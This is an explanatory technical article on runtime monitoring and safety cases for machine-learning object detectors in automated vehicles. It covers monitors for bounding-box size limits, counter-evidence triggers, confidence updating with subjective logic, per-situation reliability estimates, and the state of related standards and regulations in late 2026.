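Slowing down helps when the detector still finds obstacles, but later. Suppose heavy rain halves the detection range from 30 to 15 metres and the braking deceleration from 6 to 3 m/s². Ignoring reaction time, the highest speed at which the vehicle can stop in time also halves, from 68 to 34 km/h. Slowing down does not correct a bounding box that is too short. If the box leaves out the front half of a bus, a car overtaking the bus can still steer into it at 34 km/h, although the car collects more frames and laser points on the way.

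Stopping can be dangerous too. A robot that stops at once while supporting a person may drop them, so the safest state depends on the machine and its task. A car in the fast lane of a motorway has to detect the vehicles in the other lanes to cross to the hard shoulder. If the failed assumption concerns the main detector, the car needs another source of detections for this manoeuvre. Without one, it has to stop in its lane, where a following car may hit it.

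The survey also recommends giving every degraded mode explicit limits. A car that continues at 34 km/h in heavy rain therefore needs a safety argument for that speed in that rain. The car should return to normal driving only after the cause of the degradation has gone, and engineers should limit how often it may try to recover automatically.

European law prescribes some responses for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the car must go directly to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, after recognized misuse or damage. If the car only appears to have left its ODD, for example because of a brief positioning error, it may continue once the system confirms that it is still inside. This exception avoids needless stops but sets no time limit for the confirmation, and a car at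 30 km/h travels more than 8 metres per second.

### A specification for the size monitor

Engineers have to decide on these responses before the vehicle is on the road. For the size limit, the next table fills in the survey's list of what to specify for each monitored condition, using example values for a detector that runs ten times per second.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | No predicted box is larger than 6 by 2.5 m |
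| Signal and rate | Length and width of every box before merging, ten times per second |
| Threshold | Violation unless the length is at most 6 m and the width at most 2.5 m |
| Response and deadline | Recompute the enlargement before the planner receives the box, within 0.1 s |
| Responsible party | On-board software for the single box, the operator's safety team for trends |
| Failure of the monitor | Use the enlargement for a 12 m vehicle for all boxes; slow down and stop if the failure lasts 0.5 s |

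The last row comes from a separate recommendation in the survey, outside its list. Monitors can fail because their information is out of date, their thresholds are wrong, a service is interrupted or people receive too many alerts. Protection on the vehicle must keep working when a remote monitoring service fails.

A crashed monitor is easy to overlook because it raises no alarms, just like a working monitor when nothing is wrong. Another program could send the monitor an artificial 12-metre box once a second, without passing the box to the planner, and check that the monitor reports a violation. This test would reveal a crash or a wrong threshold.

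### Finding the evidence that would defeat a claim

Cheng explicitly stated the need to monitor the size limit, but a full safety case contains many claims whose authors may not have considered what could invalidate them. *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) proposes going through the argument one element at a time and asking which foreseeable events in operation would defeat it. Engineers add each possibility to the GSN diagram as a challenge claim, together with the counter-evidence that would support it, which is hypothetical before deployment. For each item of counter-evidence, they specify what to monitor, which criterion to apply and what value triggers a review.

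Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrate the method with the object detection component of a self-driving car. These are four of their nine items:

| Counter-evidence | Monitor | Criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection performance | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles | More than 10% above the rate in testing |
| Operating context | Camera images | Light levels, surfaces, colours and similar properties | Images outside the test distribution |
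| Camera maintenance records | Camera calibration | Time since the last calibration | More than six months |
| Software update | Software version | Change to the detection software | Version not approved |

The last two need only records, which Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also count as run-time monitoring. Such records can matter as much as sensor data. For example, if a garage fits a different camera, tests on the old one may no longer support the claim.

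The 10% trigger allows small deviations because the detector in the example comfortably exceeded its safety requirement in testing. The rate can rise by 10% and still meet the requirement, but a rise of that size shows that something has changed.

Misses are hard to count because there may be no record of one if no part of the system noticed the pedestrian and no incident followed. The count includes only misses that another sensor, a person or a later review of the recordings revealed, so it can be compared with the test rate only if these checks find nearly all misses.

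The trigger also causes frequent false alarms if it is applied over too few miles. Suppose the miss rate is 10 per 1,000 miles both in testing and on the road. About 30% of 1,000-mile periods will still contain at least 12 misses by chance and cause a false alarm. A fleet that drives 100,000 miles a day would have about 1,000 misses a day, and chance would cause a false alarm on only about one day in 1,000. But if only 5% of those miles are in one city, the miss rate there could double without setting off the fleet-wide trigger.

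### Table rows for the size limit

The method, applied literally to assumption A1 ("No vehicle is longer than 6 m or wider than 2.5 m"), sets the trigger at one larger vehicle. On most roads, a car would encounter one within the first hour, and the engineers would learn only that they should not have made the assumption.

A more useful version would state a rate and a response, such as "At most 3% of vehicles have a predicted size above the limit, and the software recomputes the enlargement for each of them". The first row of the table below is for this version, and the other two rows address detectors that underestimate long vehicles.

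| Counter-evidence | Monitor | Criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| More oversized predictions than assumed | Length and width of every box before merging | Share of tracked vehicles above 6 by 2.5 m, per 100,000 vehicles | Above 3.3% |
| A long vehicle with boxes that are too short | Full length, measured while passing the vehicle | Vehicle longer than 6 m whose predictions all stayed within the limit | One confirmed case with an error outside the tolerance |
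| Fewer oversized predictions than the traffic should cause | Predicted sizes and an independent traffic count | Predicted share divided by counted share | Below one half |

If each car meets 1,000 vehicles an hour, 100 cars would meet the 100,000 vehicles needed for the first row in an hour. The second row has a strict trigger because a single case shows that the proof's premise about errors can fail on the road. However, the second row covers only vehicles the car passes, so the operator also needs the third. A detector that never predicts more than 6 metres would satisfy the first row.

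### From a trigger to a decision

Once a trigger fires, the operator assesses its impact on the safety case. If the fleet misses too many pedestrians, the test evidence may be flawed, the environment may differ from the expected one, or the engineers may have set the trigger badly. The problem may affect the whole fleet or only one region. At a minimum, the operator has to review every branch of the argument that refers to the trigger.

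In the five-node argument, a confirmed case of an underestimated bus defeats G1, the claim that every enlarged box covers its vehicle throughout the ODD. G2 is unaffected because the enlarged boxes still contain every label in the test data. More tests on the same data would not restore G1.

The operator then has to document a rebuttal or act. According to Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, a rebuttal could be that other subsystems compensate for the weakness or that the problem arose in unusual conditions that are unlikely to recur. Possible actions include avoiding certain environments, lowering the speed limit and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. For the underestimated bus, the operator could forbid overtaking long vehicles until engineers have retrained the detector, but the software would then have to recognize long vehicles reliably. The safety case must state any such restriction at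 its top level.

The paper also suggests that an absence of significant incidents could support a rebuttal, but this is weak evidence unless the fleet has driven very far. After 100,000 kilometres without a collision, the true rate could still be as high as one collision per 33,000 kilometres, at 95% confidence. There is little evidence so far that the method works, because the paper demonstrates it only on a simplified example and leaves its evaluation in operation to future work.

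### The deployment assumptions log

Operators can monitor only the assumptions that someone has recorded, so in the final stage of AMLAS, engineers write a deployment assumptions log. In the 2025 version that Paterson and colleagues describe, the log covers the hardware, sensor types, supporting software libraries, the inputs the model is likely to receive, and how to recognize use outside its intended scope. Engineers check the real platform against the log and then test the integrated system.

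A software library can affect the size limit, for example. Paterson and colleagues describe a detector that engineers develop with one library and deploy with a lighter one, which stores the network's weights less precisely. Suppose the lighter library also rounds the base-10 logarithm of the length to one of 256 values between 0 and 1.3, which correspond to lengths from 1 to 20 metres. The rounding error can reach 0.0025, or about 3.5 centimetres for a 6-metre vehicle. Rounding alone could therefore use up an eighth of the 0.02 tolerance in the lidar example.

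In the AMLAS argument, the log provides the context for a claim that the operator will manage violated assumptions acceptably throughout the system's life. Online monitoring checks the model's performance during use, and the system may respond by switching to another component or mode. Offline monitoring looks for changes that could make the safety requirements unsuitable. For example, if EU governments agree to allow longer lorries, engineers will have to review the size limit, and the vehicle's sensors won't detect the change in law.

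AMLAS does not specify a trigger for each assumption, and Paterson and colleagues list developing monitoring mechanisms as an open question. Engineers could fill part of this gap by adding the monitor, criterion and trigger from the counter-evidence analysis to each entry in the log.

### Updating confidence in a claim

A trigger only separates acceptable readings from unacceptable ones, while evidence from operation accumulates gradually. The safety standard UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold and is linked to a claim in the safety case. Leading indicators, such as the number of low-confidence classifications, give early warning, while lagging indicators count outcomes such as accidents.

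*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) uses such indicators to update confidence in a claim during operation. The method tracks support for a claim over time, whereas confidence composition, described earlier, estimates whether a proof applies at a given moment.

Subjective logic represents an opinion about a claim by three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. After r observations in favour of the claim and s against it, they are

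b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

Without observations, the uncertainty is 1. The example system detects traffic cones at construction sites. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Herd and colleagues then added some uncertainty because the quality of the test data was not fully known.

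During operation, the software examines ten frames at a time. A frame violates the indicator if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. From the ten results, the software forms an opinion about the indicator and updates the claim:

new opinion = ¬indicator ⊠ (claim ⊕ indicator)

The cumulative fusion operator (⊕) adds the new observations to the old ones, and ¬ swaps belief and disbelief. The refuting challenger operator (⊠) then moves part of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence that the indicator was violated, and leaves the uncertainty unchanged.

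Suppose a claim has 96 observations in favour and 4 against, and two of the next ten frames violate the indicator. The disbelief in the indicator is 2/12, so if the penalty moves exactly that share, a sixth of the belief becomes disbelief:

| Stage | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ten frames | 0.941 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| After adding the ten results | 0.929 | 0.054 | 0.018 |
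| After the penalty | 0.774 | 0.208 | 0.018 |

Ordinary counting would have lowered the belief by only about 0.01. Herd and colleagues chose the larger penalty so that confidence falls immediately after a violation. In this example, restoring the original belief would take 32 groups of ten frames without a violation, or only 32 seconds at ten frames per second. The method treats the groups as independent, although consecutive frames are similar, and Herd and colleagues leave a correction to future work.

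The indicator in the experiment can also raise confidence when it shouldn't. A frame without cones counts as a success, so driving along an empty road raises confidence in the claim that the detector finds cones. A detector that misses 40% of the cones in every frame never violates the indicator, although it performs far worse than in testing. Engineers could exclude empty frames and set the threshold closer to the miss rate claimed in the safety case.

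Herd and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA simulator with the camera detector YOLOv8. In the scenarios shown, belief fell after violations and recovered slowly, while uncertainty decreased as evidence accumulated. The tests did not measure whether the confidence values matched the detector's true reliability. The simulator supplied the position of every cone, which a vehicle on the road would not have.

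An indicator based on the size limit doesn't require the vehicles' true positions, because software can count oversized boxes exactly. But if a detector predicts that every bus is 5.8 metres long, each group of frames wrongly strengthens the claim that the boxes cover their vehicles. The operator should therefore link this indicator only to the claim about predicted sizes and require other evidence for containment.

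### Estimating reliability by situation

A single confidence value can also hide poor performance in rare conditions. *CUBICS* divides the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and estimates the detector's reliability separately for each. When the software can't determine which situation applies, it splits the evidence in proportion to each situation's estimated probability. For example, if the detector fails when the software estimates an 80% chance of one situation and a 20% chance of another, it adds 0.8 failures to the first and 0.2 to the second.

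The method was tested on YOLOv12, a camera detector trained on BDD100K, using that dataset's validation images. The table shows the results for people, where the expected success rate is a slightly smoothed version of the share found:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
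| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The overall success rate of 65% does not show the poor result in fog. That result comes from only 22 people, but if the detections were independent, the true rate would probably be between 10% and 44%, still well below 65%. The paper uses this situation as an example of performance that seems adequate but uncertain, which does not fit a rate of 25%. An operator would have good reason to exclude such fog from the ODD until there are more data.

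With even less evidence, the estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption. The data contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. *CUBICS* gives an expected success rate of 33% instead of 0%, with an uncertainty of 0.67. This value should prompt more testing rather than be treated as a measured success rate.

Splitting the evidence between conditions can make a rare condition look safer than it is. Suppose the detector fails in 10% of rainy cases and 2% of dry ones, and dry cases are nine times as common. If the software always assigns the true condition a probability of 80%, many dry successes count towards rain, and the estimated failure rate in rain settles at about 4.5%. In a test with deliberately misassigned evidence, counting clear days towards foggy dawns also made the estimate for fog too optimistic. The effect was weaker for snowy nights, which had more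 data of their own.

A synthetic test also used 5,000 simulated cycles and eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day. The estimates approached the failure rates built into the simulation. But the software always knew which situation applied, so this test did not check the rule for splitting evidence.

Defining situations more finely requires far more data. The six features in the earlier stop sign example have 1,728 combinations, so the 24,650 labelled people in the BDD100K test would average about 14 per combination. *CUBICS* also never discounts old observations, so years of good results can hide a recent decline. It counts missing a distant pedestrian the same as missing one directly ahead.

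Short and long vehicles could also have separate estimates. On the road, however, the software would sort vehicles by predicted length, so a bus predicted to be 5.8 metres long would count as short. Separate estimates would be meaningful only if the operator took vehicle length from labelled recordings or measured it another way.

### Standards and law in late 2026

Besides UL 4600, two ISO standards guide this work, although none of the three is itself a law. ISO 21448, published in 2022, concerns hazards that arise without a fault, because a function is inadequate for the situation or people misuse it. A working detector that draws a 5.8-metre box around a bus is a hazard of this kind. The standard includes monitoring after release. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and includes measures during operation. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document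 that ISO can publish before there is a full standard.

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted a Global Technical Regulation on automated driving systems. According to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), manufacturers must have audited safety processes throughout the system's life and provide structured evidence that it poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor and report its performance in service, and vehicles must store data about automated driving. The regulation takes effect through each country's rulemaking (Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It does not cover driver assistance (CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*), so a pedestrian emergency brake in an ordinary car would fall outside it.

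A parallel draft, UN Regulation No. 185, covers the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems under an agreement by which countries recognize each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. It is adopted six months after notification unless more than a fifth of them object, so it was not yet in force in early December 2026.

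| Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| UN Global Technical Regulation | Adopted in June 2026; countries have to implement it |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Draft; objections possible until the end of January 2027 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, amended by 2026/481 | In force |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed; full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 |

The EU amendment of March 2026 removes the limit of 1,500 vehicles per type and year for automated valet parking and requires a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD. Manufacturers must specify the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to (the "smallest relevant object"), and tests place such an object in the car's path. This is an assumption about the minimum size of objects, but the box proofs need an assumption about their maximum size.

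In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to set up monitoring of how authorized vehicles perform on the road. In 2025, the government announced a 2027 target for implementing the Act in full.

The UN drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation. This makes the quality of the safety case especially important. If a manufacturer leaves the size limit out of its argument, an auditor may have no reason to ask how the vehicle monitors that limit.

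In October 2026, the European Commission proposed that the UN rules also include leading safety performance indicators, measurable criteria for classifying reportable events, and an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures (GlobalAutoRegs). Under such rules, a manufacturer could use a sudden fall in the share of vehicles predicted to be longer than 6 metres as a leading indicator. It could then investigate, before any of its cars hit a bus, whether the detector had begun to underestimate the length of buses.
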